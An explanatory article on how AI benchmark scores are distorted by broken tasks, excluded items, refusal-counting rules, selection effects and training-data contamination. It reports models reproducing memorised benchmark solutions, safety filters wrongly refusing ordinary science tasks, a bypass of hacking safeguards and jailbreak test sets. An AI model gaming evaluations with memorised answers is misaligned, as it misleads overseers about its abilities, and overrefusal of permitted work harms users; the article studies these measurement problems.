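The 59.4% flaw rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited. The 82 tasks known to be faulty are 16.4% of the full 500, and OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The audit was also unlikely to find tests that were too lenient, because a task that accepts bad solutions will not usually appear on a list of failures.

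If the 82 faulty tasks cannot be solved without prior knowledge of the fixes, a model without that knowledge could score at most 83.6%, only 2.7 percentage points above the best model's 80.9%. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not mention, and GPT-5.2 noted in its written reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. When OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, all three reproduced original fixes or task descriptions for some tasks.

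OpenAI concluded that higher SWE-bench Verified scores increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. It stopped reporting these scores and urged other developers to stop too.

### When a fair exclusion also raises the score

OpenAI could instead have deleted the 82 faulty tasks and kept the other 418. Two hypothetical models illustrate the effect. Each solves 404 of the 500 tasks, including all 362 that OpenAI did not audit. Model X solves none of the faulty tasks and 42 of the 56 audited tasks in which reviewers found no fault. Model Y solves 31 of the faulty tasks, because it has memorised their solutions, but only 11 of the 56.

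| Tasks counted | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 404, 80.8% | 404, 80.8% |
| Without the 82 faulty tasks | 404 of 418, 96.7% | 373 of 418, 89.2% |
| Without all 138 audited tasks | 362 of 362, 100% | 362 of 362, 100% |

Removing the faulty tasks is justified. It also raises X's score by 16 points and reveals a difference between X and Y, which had looked equal. Removing every task that models often fail would be much quicker, since nobody would have to read the tasks, but it would also remove the 56 sound tasks that best separate X from Y, and both models would get a perfect score.

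A developer can't avoid this problem by leaving hard items alone. Broken items produce failures, so a search for them naturally starts among the failures, and a thorough search there will find many. If a developer removed 82 items, nearly all of them failures, a reader can't tell from that alone whether the developer was careful or self-serving. The reader would need to know who judged the items, whether they saw the model's results first, and whether they applied the same standard to items the model passed.

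### The recommended replacement was also faulty

In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a test with longer and more realistic tasks. Later that year OpenAI audited it too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had climbed from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then had AI agents run the code and investigate each flagged task several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each flagged task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI settled on an estimate that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

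This audit looked for both strict tests and lenient ones, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers judged lenient tests to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, but the agents found that fault in only 4.1%. This was the largest difference between the two reviews, and it matters because lenient tests raise scores rather than lowering them as strict tests do.

The best model scored 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks were broken, only 482 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. Lenient tests could account for about 69 of these. In the other 36 or more, the model passed despite overly strict tests or vague or misleading instructions, perhaps by guessing well or by knowing the original solution. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already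 dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories.

So nobody could say in advance whether removing the broken tasks would raise or lower that model's score. Its score on the remaining 482 tasks would fall to 70% if it had passed all 249 broken ones, and rise to 100% if it had passed only 105. This range assumes the engineers' verdicts are correct, and the agents' lower count would give a different one.

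### Tests made from earlier failures

OpenAI had the opposite problem in its tests of whether models refuse harmful requests, because the items had become too easy. It planned to stop publishing the saturated test, the Standard Disallowed Content Evaluation, and replace it with a harder one called Production Benchmarks. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, OpenAI described the Standard set as an earlier evaluation and reported results from the harder one.

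Production Benchmarks consist of conversations modelled on difficult examples from real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, says that OpenAI deliberately chose cases that its models at the time handled imperfectly, and that the error rates do not represent average use. The main measure is now the "safe completion rate", the share of cases in which neither the model's response nor its actions break OpenAI's safety policies. The August card used "not_unsafe", which covered only the model's output. OpenAI tests the model without the additional filters that protect the public product. It reports that Astra matched or outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol across its safety evaluations. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again has a section on challenging prompts.

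The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 reports scores on such a set in more detail. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not break policy.

| Category | GPT-5.5 Instant, original | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 91.3 | 96.7 | 95.9 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 95.7 | 98.7 | 99.7 |
| Extremism | 92.5 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Hate | 100.0 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
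| Self-harm | 84.4 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Gore | 60.4 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 83.6 | 97.0 | 91.4 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 82.9 | 93.9 | 92.2 |

OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol was comparable to the June model except on gore and sexual content, where it did worse. OpenAI added a further safeguard outside the model for sexual content. A developer that still published only a Standard set with nearly perfect scores might have had no such declines to report, so by publishing results on the harder set, OpenAI disclosed weaknesses that might otherwise have gone unreported.

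The fall of nearly four points on extremism was not statistically significant, which suggests the category has few prompts. OpenAI does not give the number beside the scores, but 94.3%, 92.5% and 90.6% are what a model would get by passing 50, 49 and 48 of 53 prompts. In that case the decline would be a difference of two prompts, though the set could also be a multiple of 53.

### What happens when a test selects for failure

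Building a test from a model's failures creates a statistical trap. Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts, and its current model, A, fails 100 difficult ones half the time and the other 900 only 2% of the time. In one run, A should fail about 50 of the difficult prompts and 18 of the others, or 68 in total, for a failure rate of 6.8%.

The developer puts those 68 prompts into a new test and runs A on them again. A should now fail about 25 of the 50 difficult prompts and 0.36 of the 18 others, or 37% overall. A hasn't changed, but it failed some of the prompts the first time through bad luck that didn't repeat. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

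If the developer saves effort by reusing A's original answers, A fails 100% of the new test, because the test contains only prompts that A originally failed. A new model, B, that is exactly as good as A and has trouble with the same prompts will fail 37%. The developer could then announce that the failure rate had fallen from 100% to 37%, even though nothing had improved.

Running A again removes that error, but a less obvious one can remain. Suppose model C is also as good as A overall but has trouble with a different, unrelated 100 prompts. The 68 prompts are then no harder than average for C, so it should fail only 6.8% of them. The test favours C because the developer chose the prompts to be hard for A. A fourth model, D, fails the difficult prompts only 25% of the time, but fails the others 5% of the time instead of 2%.

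| Model | Failures on all 1,000 prompts | Failures on the 68 selected prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A, original answers reused | 6.8% | 100% |
| A, run again | 6.8% | 37% |
| B, same weak spots as A | 6.8% | 37% |
| C, unrelated weak spots | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| D, better on A's difficult prompts, worse on the rest | 7.0% | 20% |

D is slightly worse than A overall, yet it appears to have cut failures almost in half. An easy test set would show D's decline. When every model scores close to perfect on an easy set, it can't rank good models, but a developer that retires it loses a way to detect that a new model has begun to fail ordinary requests.

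OpenAI avoids the crudest version of this error. Its cards say that the comparison figures come from the latest versions of earlier models, and those models score far above zero on Production Benchmarks. They would score at or near zero if OpenAI simply counted their original failures against them. C's advantage is harder to remove. OpenAI acknowledges it in the Astra card for a test of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. Other models had written the prompts specifically to defeat earlier GPT models, so OpenAI says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are expected. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce Astra's training data, which helps show that Astra did not just learn one attacker's methods, but both halves still target Astra's predecessors.

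Testing on a second set of prompts can sometimes show whether selection explains a result. OpenAI measures factual errors on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged as wrong, so this set selects for those models' failures. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors on it than GPT-5.5 Instant. The reduction was about the same on a set that OpenAI describes as representative of fact-heavy conversations, and on a set of difficult medical, legal and financial questions. If selection had produced most of the gain, the reduction should have been much larger on the flagged conversations than on the representative set.

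### From hard prompts to ordinary use

A failure rate on selected prompts doesn't reveal the failure rate in ordinary use, even when the selection method is known. In the example, A could have a 6.8% chance of failing each of the 1,000 prompts, in which case it would fail 6.8% of the selected set when run again. If it instead always fails 68 prompts and never fails the other 932, it would fail the whole selected set again. The same ordinary failure rate of 6.8% is therefore compatible with any rate from 6.8% to 100% on the selected set.

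OpenAI does make one such conversion, in a test of whether a model treats users differently depending on whether their names sound male or female. The test uses more than 600 prompts that drew highly biased answers from GPT-4o mini. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), these prompts are an order of magnitude more difficult than normal traffic, so the company divides the measured bias by ten to estimate what users would see. But the right divisor depends on the model. In the example above, it would be about 5.5 for A, 2.8 for D and 1 for C, so a divisor that is right for the model whose failures supplied the prompts may be quite wrong for its successors.

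A better way to estimate how often people will meet a problem in ordinary use is to sample that use. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took anonymised conversations broadly typical of recent use of GPT-5.2 Thinking, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and used automatic labels to find violations. It estimated that 99.9534% of the new model's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves about 466 violations per million. The card also reports results on challenging prompts, which measure how the model handles problems too rare to study in a sample of ordinary conversations.

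The sample also has weaknesses. People may use a new model differently from the old one, and OpenAI can't fully recreate the files, tools and settings behind each conversation. OpenAI uses the estimates mainly to check for large deteriorations.

The two kinds of evidence can also conflict. In simulated conversations about self-harm, designed to be difficult, the share of acceptable messages fell from 96.7% for the June model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant decline. When OpenAI tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in bad responses. The simulation may exaggerate a problem that hardly occurs in practice, or the problem may be real but too rare for the test with real users to detect. If one message in 10,000 were as difficult as those in the simulation, the same decline would raise the number of bad responses from about three per million messages to about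 ten. OpenAI said it would keep monitoring after the launch and investigate why the two results differed.

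## Dropping test items that could not be run or scored

A fair benchmark task can still fail to run on a developer's servers. SWE-bench Verified, the coding test whose faulty tasks OpenAI audited, also has tasks like this. In 2025, developers reported scores on 477, 489 or all 500 of its tasks.

### Why fair tasks fail

To set up a SWE-bench task, an evaluator has to rebuild a Python project as it stood when someone reported a bug, with the library versions it used then. The evaluator can then check the setup without any AI model by applying the original developers' fix and running the tests. If that fix fails, a model's correct fix will probably fail too.

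Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, describes two typical reasons that items can't be run or scored on its methods page, *SWE-bench Verified*. Some tests need network access, which the group blocks to prevent cheating, and some versions of a project are incompatible with the libraries the task specifies. OpenAI notes that a test's result can also depend on the operating system or Python version.

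Some tasks are too big to run. The GraphWalks test fills a model's input with a large network of linked points, and the model must trace paths through it. Half of the problems that Anthropic used for Claude Mythos Preview exceed the million-token limit of its public programming interface (API), so outsiders can't reproduce the result. Tokens are fragments of words.

Scoring can also fail after the model has answered. Anthropic used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade answers on two tests of how well models read charts and scientific figures. The grader sometimes failed to produce a properly formatted verdict, particularly when the tested model had used its tools at length. These failures lowered scores, so Anthropic switched to a newer grader and retested its older models.

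Other work never becomes a test item because no program could score it. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) describe a benchmark of long professional tasks based on projects that experts had already completed. They would reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", which has no checkable target, but accept a task to reproduce an existing game, because a program can compare the maps and characters with the original. A high score is therefore much stronger evidence of ability on work with a checkable result than on open-ended design.

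### One benchmark, four denominators

Anthropic could run 489 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Notebookcheck's *Anthropic launches smarter Claude 3.7 Sonnet AI that can play Pokémon Red* reprints the announcement, which lists the other 11 tasks. Anthropic counted them as failures in its main score, to match the official leaderboard, but left them out of two other figures: 63.7% for a single attempt at each task, and 70.3% for a method that made several attempts and used a scoring model to choose the best. Counting the 11 tasks as failures lowers the single-attempt figure from 63.7% to 62.3%.

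Anthropic had all 500 tasks running by its next major release. *Introducing Claude 4* reports scores on the full set and notes that the OpenAI scores it shows for comparison cover only 477 tasks.

OpenAI again used 477 tasks for GPT-5 that August. According to *Introducing GPT‑5*, every run uses the same fixed subset, so the company did not choose new tasks to drop for each model. *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) confirms the score of 74.9% and lists the 23 omitted tasks. It describes them once as problems that "could not run" and once as problems whose solutions "did not reliably pass". The difference matters a little because an evaluator can often score an unreliable task by running it several times.

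Only four tasks are on both OpenAI's list of 23 dropped tasks and Anthropic's list of 11, so Anthropic's servers could run 19 of the tasks that OpenAI dropped, and OpenAI's could run seven of the tasks that Anthropic dropped. Most of these failures came from the companies' own set-ups. Anthropic later ran all 500 tasks, which suggests that engineers could fix such failures given enough time. Readers can compare the lists only because both companies named the tasks they dropped. Epoch AI, which drops 16 of the 500 tasks, calls such exclusions fairly common.

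### How far missing tasks can move a score

The imaginary hacking test had a possible range of 63% to 79%, and the same reasoning works for any benchmark. Suppose it has N tasks, the developer counts n of them, and the model solves x of those. The model could fail all N − n missing tasks or solve them all, so:

x/N ≤ full score ≤ (x + N − n)/N

GPT-5's score of 74.9% on 477 tasks means it solved about 357. (No whole number of tasks gives exactly 74.9%, so the score is probably an average of several runs.) On all 500 tasks, it would score between 71.4% (357/500), if it failed the other 23, and 76.0% (380/500), if it solved them all.

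| Model and test | Tasks counted | Reported score | Lowest full score | Highest full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | 477 of 500 | 74.9% | 71.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts, SWE-bench Verified | 489 of 500 | 70.3% | 68.8% | 71.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Cybench | 35 of 40 | 100% | 87.5% | 100% |

The width of the range is (N − n)/N, the share of tasks missing. The Cybench range is 12.5 points wide with five tasks missing, while GPT-5's range is only 4.6 points wide with 23 missing.

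These bounds settle some comparisons. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 69.1% on the same 477 tasks. Even if o3 could solve all 23 missing tasks and GPT-5 none of them, GPT-5 would still lead by 71.4% to 70.5%. GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic reports at 72.7% on all 500 tasks, is less certain because GPT-5 would need to solve at least seven of the missing 23 to stay ahead. It probably could, since it solved about three-quarters of the others.

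The true effect of an exclusion is usually much smaller than the bounds allow. It equals the share of tasks missing multiplied by the difference between the model's success rates on the counted and the missing tasks:

reported score − full score = (N − n)/N × (success rate on counted tasks − success rate on missing tasks)

If GPT-5 could solve half of the missing tasks, for example, its reported score would be 1.1 points too high (4.6% of the 24.9-point gap between that score and 50%). If it solved them as often as the other tasks, excluding them would not change the score.

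Epoch AI could check this for its own 16 exclusions because the benchmark's official leaderboard had results for them. GPT-5 Mini scored 59.9% there on all 500 tasks and would have scored 59.8% without the 16. It must have solved about ten of the 16, which is close to its success rate on the others. In the worst case, a model that solved all 484 counted tasks and none of the excluded ones would score 100% instead of 96.8%, an error of 3.2 points. Epoch AI expects a far smaller effect because 11 of the 16 tasks were each solved in at least one leaderboard run. If a model solved those 11 as well as the 484, the error would be one point.

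That result is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence about GPT-5's performance on OpenAI's 23 tasks, because it comes from running GPT-5 Mini on Epoch AI's 16.

Cybench is a harder case. Anthropic left out five challenges, citing "infrastructural constraints", and did not name them beside the score. It also judged the benchmark saturated and no longer informative enough. But if Mythos Preview would have failed some of the five, those challenges could still separate strong models. Anthropic did have other evidence for its judgement, since the model had saturated nearly all of the company's similar tests and could find new weaknesses in real software.

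Small exclusions matter more as scores converge near the top. In September 2026, the *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard run by the testing company Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first at 97.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol third at 96.2%, a gap of four tasks out of 500. If one developer dropped 23 tasks and the other dropped none, the reported scores couldn't show which model was better. Vals AI has since archived the leaderboard because scores had saturated.

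### Missing at random and not at random

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out the distinctions that researchers still use for missing data. They concern whether the reason a result is missing is related to what the result would have been.

If a disk fails and wipes out 100 of 1,000 results, regardless of which tasks they came from, statisticians call the lost results "missing completely at random". The remaining 900 are a fair sample, so the score is slightly less precise but not biased.

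Results can be "missing at random" even when they go missing in a pattern, as long as information the evaluator has recorded fully explains that pattern. Say a benchmark has 400 tasks from project A and 100 from project B, but half of B's tasks won't install. The model solves 320 of A's tasks and 20 of the 50 from B that ran, which is 340 of 450, or 75.6%. If B's missing tasks are otherwise like the ones that ran, the model would have solved about 40 of B's 100 tasks, so the evaluator can correct the score to 360 of 500, or 72%.

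Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a result is missing depends on the result itself, even after the evaluator accounts for everything recorded. Suppose a model would solve 60 of 100 tasks if none crashed. When it gets stuck, it tends to repeat the same steps until the program crashes, so crashes remove 20 of its 40 failures but only three of its 60 successes. The evaluator sees 57 successes in 77 completed tasks and reports 74% instead of 60%. The evaluator can't detect this error from the 77 results, and adding more tasks of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it.

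Excluding a task is easier to justify if the problem existed before the model started work. Anthropic tested its SWE-bench set-up with the original developers' fixes, so Claude's performance could not have determined which tasks failed. Tasks with such problems can still be unusual. For example, a challenge that needs several connected machines is harder to host and may also be harder to solve. Crashes, refusals and timeouts depend on what the model does, so an evaluator who drops the affected tasks has much less reason to treat the remaining ones as typical.

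How often Anthropic's old grader gave unreadable verdicts also depended on what the model did, with more of them after long sessions with tools. Counting these verdicts as failures made scores too low, but dropping them could have made scores too high if the model worked longest on the questions it found hardest. Anthropic avoided both errors by having a better grader score the answers.

### Eye photographs that an AI would not grade

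Medical AI offers an older example of results that depend on which inputs a system accepts. Google developed a program that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and tried it in clinics in Thailand. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (Beede et al., 2020) reports that in the first six months the program rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, because their quality was too low for it to grade.

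Google had built the program to reject poor images so that it would not give unreliable diagnoses. But many nurses took the photographs in rooms they could not make dark enough, and patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist, sometimes on another day.

If the program had been right about 90% of the images it graded, a report on those images alone would give its accuracy as 90%, even though it would have graded only 71% of all the images correctly. Its accuracy on all the images could have been at most 92%, if it would have been right about every rejected image. The rejected images may also have been atypical. Cataracts blur photographs of the retina and are more common in people with diabetes, so a program can reject a disproportionate number of images from the patients who most need screening.

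A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning in a multisite national screening programme* (Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2022), followed 7,651 patients. The deep-learning system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists who checked the images. Clinics referred 31.5% of patients, including those with ungradable images as well as those with signs of disease or poor eyesight. Counting ungradable images as referrals keeps those patients in the denominator and shows the extra work for specialists.

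### Three ways to count a refusal

Safety filters on language models present evaluators with a similar choice. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, with filters that screened each request for topics such as hacking and biology. When a filter flagged a request in Anthropic's own apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over. Evaluators who used the API got a refusal, and could either count it as a failure or have Opus 4.8 try the request.

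Fable 5 refused about 35% of tasks on Agents' Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Its filters misclassified science questions as requests about hacking or biology and handed the tasks to Opus 4.8 partway through. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 handled alone, 17.6% on those Opus 4.8 took over, and 22.0% overall.

| How to count a refused task | Score | What the score estimates |
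|---|---|---|
| As a failure | about 14.8% (22.8% of 65%) | What Fable 5 achieves with no backup |
| As missing | 22.8% | What Fable 5 achieves on tasks its filters allow |
| As work by a composite system | 22.0% | What a customer gets from the two models together |

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 24.0% on the whole test. Fable 5 looks almost as good as GPT-5.5 under the second and third rules but far behind it under the first.

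The published figures are slightly inconsistent. If Opus 4.8 had taken over in 35% of tasks, the overall rate would be 21.0%. A rate of 22.0% implies that it took over in about 15% of tasks, so the evaluators may have counted refusals and takeovers differently. If it took over in 15%, the score in the table's first row would be about 19.3%.

None of the three scores measures what Fable 5 could do without its filters. With 35% of tasks missing, the bounds formula gives a range of 14.8% to 49.8% for that score. The missing tasks, where Opus 4.8 took over, were no harder than the others for GPT-5.5. It scored 23.8% on what appear to be the same tasks that Fable 5 handled alone and 24.0% on the full set, so it must have passed about 24% or 25% of the missing ones. The change of model therefore probably explains most of Fable 5's lower rate on those tasks, though they could still have been harder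 for Fable 5 in particular.

The rule for counting refusals can greatly change a model's score in one subject while barely changing its average. Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8's answers and once with every refusal counted as a failure. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. But on GPQA Diamond, a subset of the GPQA science test, Fable 5 fell from 93.18% and second place to 55.56% (110 of 198 questions) and 94th place. The overall index would badly mislead a chemist who wants to use the model.

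Blended scores, which combine answers from more than one model, have become common. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5, it let Opus 4.8 answer the blocked requests, which happened in about 8% of tasks. Anthropic had said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but science questions are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Fable 5 refused 9% of questions and the blended score was 53%. Since Opus 4.8 answered only the refused questions, at least 44 of those 53 points came from Fable 5.

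The effect also depends on how good the backup model is. Digital Applied (2026), summarising Anthropic's system card, reports that Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench, a test of work in a computer's command line. Yet Fable 5 finished only slightly behind Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, on almost every coding test. Refusals on a fifth of trials would have lowered Fable 5's score far more if Anthropic had counted them as failures.

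Excluding tasks that a model refused can change which model scores higher. Tessl, a software company, compared Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on 917 tasks that both completed. Fable 5 averaged 92.9 points and Opus 4.8 averaged 92.0. Tessl disclosed that it had left out 26 tasks that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 finished. Scoring those refusals as zero would lower Fable 5's average over all 943 tasks to 90.3, and Opus 4.8 would overtake it by averaging more than about 32 points on the 26 tasks.

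### Filters that change or leave no trace

A composite score may soon be out of date because a developer can adjust its filters after launch. The US government restricted access to Fable 5 in June because of a way to bypass its hacking safeguards, and AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic restored it worldwide on July 1. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back*, from a company that sells training data, compared the original and restored versions on its coding benchmark. The score fell by about 10 points to 54.8%. Almost all of the loss came from tasks that involve diagnosing faults from the records of a running system, where the score dropped from 69.67% to 50.33%. The score hardly changed on a second Mercor benchmark, which tests office work.

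At launch Anthropic had also planned safeguards that evaluators would not have been able to see. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's description of how Fable 5 would handle some requests about building advanced AI. Anthropic would make Fable 5 less effective, for example by altering the request or adjusting the model's internal activity, rather than switch to another model. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

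An evaluator could not have chosen among the three counting rules for those requests, because a weakened answer looks like a normal one. Anthropic reversed the plan within 48 hours. According to thezvi, it promised that Opus 4.8 would visibly take over and that the API would give a reason for each refusal.

Since then, Anthropic has narrowed some of its filters, and testers have labelled their results more clearly. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Claude Opus 5, unlike Fable 5, does not pass biology and chemistry questions to another model. The article lists Opus 5 at 61 on Artificial Analysis's index and Fable 5 at 60 "with fallback". The gap is small enough that Opus 4.8's contribution to Fable 5's score could affect which ranks higher.

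Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* now shows Claude Opus 5.5 in first place with 38.2% on the original version, which lists 147 public tasks. A newer version has 122, so anyone comparing scores needs to check which version they come from.

### When time runs out

Evaluators have to limit how long a model can work, and most count an unfinished task as a failure. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, each with a fixed time limit. A model completes fewer steps within the limit on slower servers, so its score can depend on the equipment. Anthropic ran Mythos Preview through its ordinary commercial service so that the score would reflect the speed customers get. The model averaged 82% over five attempts at each task.

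Anthropic argued that the test's time limits could hide real ability, especially in models that reason at length before acting. It also thought that some tasks were ambiguous or allowed the model too little computing power, so it reran the test with the corrections from version 2.1 and a four-hour limit, roughly four times the original.

| Model | Version 2.0, original limits | With 2.1 corrections and four hours | Failures removed |
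|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 82% | 92.1% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.3% | 75.3% | 22% |

More than half of Mythos Preview's failures disappeared, and its lead over GPT-5.4 grew from 13.7 points to 16.8. Because Anthropic made both changes at once, readers can't tell from the figures how many failures came from the time limit and how many from faulty tasks. Anthropic published no score for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro under the new conditions because it had struggled to reproduce that model's earlier results. Publishing both of Mythos Preview's scores was more useful than replacing the lower one, because some customers need an answer within an hour and others can wait.

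Longer limits cost more but can nearly eliminate the problem. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI limits how much text a model can process instead of how long it can run, which removes the effect of slow servers. A model that reaches the limit must submit whatever it has written so far. Epoch AI set the limit high enough that models have reached it only in abnormal cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

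In a test of dangerous abilities, a tight token limit makes a model look safer than it is, because a real attacker can let it run longer. Outside testers gave an early version of Mythos Preview several simulated networks to attack. It completed one attack that would take an expert more than ten hours, but reached the token limit before finishing another on a simulated industrial control system. Anthropic describes these results as a lower bound because the model was still improving as it approached the limit.

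## Removing test items the model may have seen in training

If the answer to a task was in the training data, a correct reply may reflect memory rather than skill, even when the task runs perfectly.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 includes an example in which the model gave the correct answer after incorrect working. The question, from the American school maths competition AIME, asks for a probability as a fraction m/n in lowest terms, and then for m + n. The model subtracted one case too many, arrived at 27,903/32,768, and wrote that 27,903 + 32,768 = 237. The sum is actually 60,671, but 237 is the right answer to the question because the correct fraction is 109/128. A program that checks only the final number would mark this reply correct.

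An answer that a model only recalls from training shouldn't count as evidence of mathematical skill. Other cases are less clear, because a model that has seen a problem may also be able to solve it. On one coding task, Anthropic watched Claude Mythos Preview derive, build and test its own fix, then finish with code that contained the exact helper functions of the reference solution. Nobody can be sure whether it would have passed without remembering the solution. Developers have to decide what counts as a sign of memorisation, how strong the sign must be, and which models' answers to check, so two careful teams could remove different items from the same test.

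### Filtering the training data

Developers can try to keep test material out of the training data before training starts. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic dropped any document that contained at least five exact question-and-answer pairs from a benchmark. For longer tests, it cut each text into overlapping runs of 20 tokens and dropped documents that shared more than 40% of these runs with a test.

Both cutoffs let some test material through. A document with four exact pairs passes the first filter. Light paraphrasing can get a document past the second, because changing one token breaks the match for every run that includes it. If 4% of the tokens in a copied test are changed at random, about 44% of the runs still match (0.96²⁰) and the filter removes the copy, but at 5% only about 36% match and the copy stays. A stricter cutoff would catch it, but would also discard more documents that just happen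 to quote the same material. Anthropic still found rephrased AIME questions, official solutions and model-written answers in the training data after this filtering.

Some benchmark authors add a canary string, an arbitrary sequence of characters that marks a document to be left out of training. Anthropic dropped documents with these strings. *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Google chooses not to filter on them and uses other methods, and that Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 can both reproduce them. Opus 4.5's ability to do so suggests that some marked documents got past Anthropic's filter. It doesn't show that those documents contained test questions, since people also put the strings in blog posts about evaluations.

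### How Anthropic screened its coding scores

Because filters miss some test items, developers also look for signs of memorisation in a model's answers. In April 2026 Anthropic checked Mythos Preview's answers on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers nine programming languages. A Claude model acting as auditor compared each submitted fix with the reference fix and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that Mythos Preview had memorised it. Signs of memorisation included code that matched the reference where other approaches would have worked, and distinctive comments that matched. The auditor's instructions were to discount overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway. A separate rule flagged long matches between the comments in the two fixes.

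Anthropic ran both checks on every attempt by Mythos Preview and by older Claude models. It removed a task for all models if any attempt by any of them was flagged, then recalculated every model's score on the remaining tasks. It repeated this at every possible cutoff for the auditor's estimate. At 0.7, its reference cutoff, the filter removed 8–15% of each test, and Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

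Anthropic calls the union rule conservative because it also removes tasks that only the older models may have memorised. It is doubtful, though, that the rule gives a conservative estimate of a new model's lead over an older one. Suppose the new model solves 94 of 100 tasks and the old one solves 81, and both solve five tasks that only the old one had memorised. Without those five, the scores are 89 of 95 (93.7%) and 76 of 95 (80.0%), so the lead grows from 13 points to 13.7.

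Checking every attempt also produces more false alarms. If three models make five attempts each and the auditor wrongly flags 1% of attempts, about 14% of clean tasks will get at least one flag (1 − 0.99¹⁵), provided the errors are independent. That is close to the share Anthropic removed at the 0.7 cutoff, so many of the removed tasks may have been clean. Anthropic chose this cutoff to miss as few memorised tasks as possible, which meant accepting more false alarms.

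### What a threshold sweep can rule out

A developer that reports scores at a single cutoff may have tried several and chosen the one that made its model look best. Reporting scores across the full range of cutoffs removes that suspicion. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead throughout, although the scores became unstable at the strictest cutoffs, where fewer than about 30 tasks remained.

But a sweep changes only the cutoff, not the auditor. If a model learned the idea behind a fix and wrote it in its own words, the auditor would give the fix a low score, and the task would stay in the test at nearly every cutoff. For example, the `edit_only` parameter that GPT-5.2 learned from a later version of the software might not look like copying. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect but gives no error rate.

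The published figures are enough for a rough estimate of how much memorisation the auditor would have to miss before the lead disappeared. The table is based on the worst case for Mythos Preview, in which the filter removed 15% of the tasks and cut the lead by the full 3.5 points.

| Test | Tasks | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 | Lead | Lead after filter, at worst | Missed tasks needed to erase it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
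| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 | 20.9 | about 130 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 | 9.6 | about 41 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 | 6.0 | about 15 |

It's hard to believe that the auditor missed 130 memorised tasks on Pro, which is more than the filter removed there, but it could much more easily have missed 15 on Multilingual. Anthropic's general conclusion that memorisation does not explain the improvement is therefore well supported for Pro and less so for Multilingual. The company adds that Mythos Preview made similar gains on internal tests that were never in any training data. This is good evidence for Anthropic, but outsiders can't check it.

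### Whether the filter removes hard tasks

The older models did worse on the flagged tasks than on the others. As Anthropic loosened the filter and put flagged tasks back in the test, the older models' scores fell while Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic considers this consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some difficult tasks that the older models could not solve.

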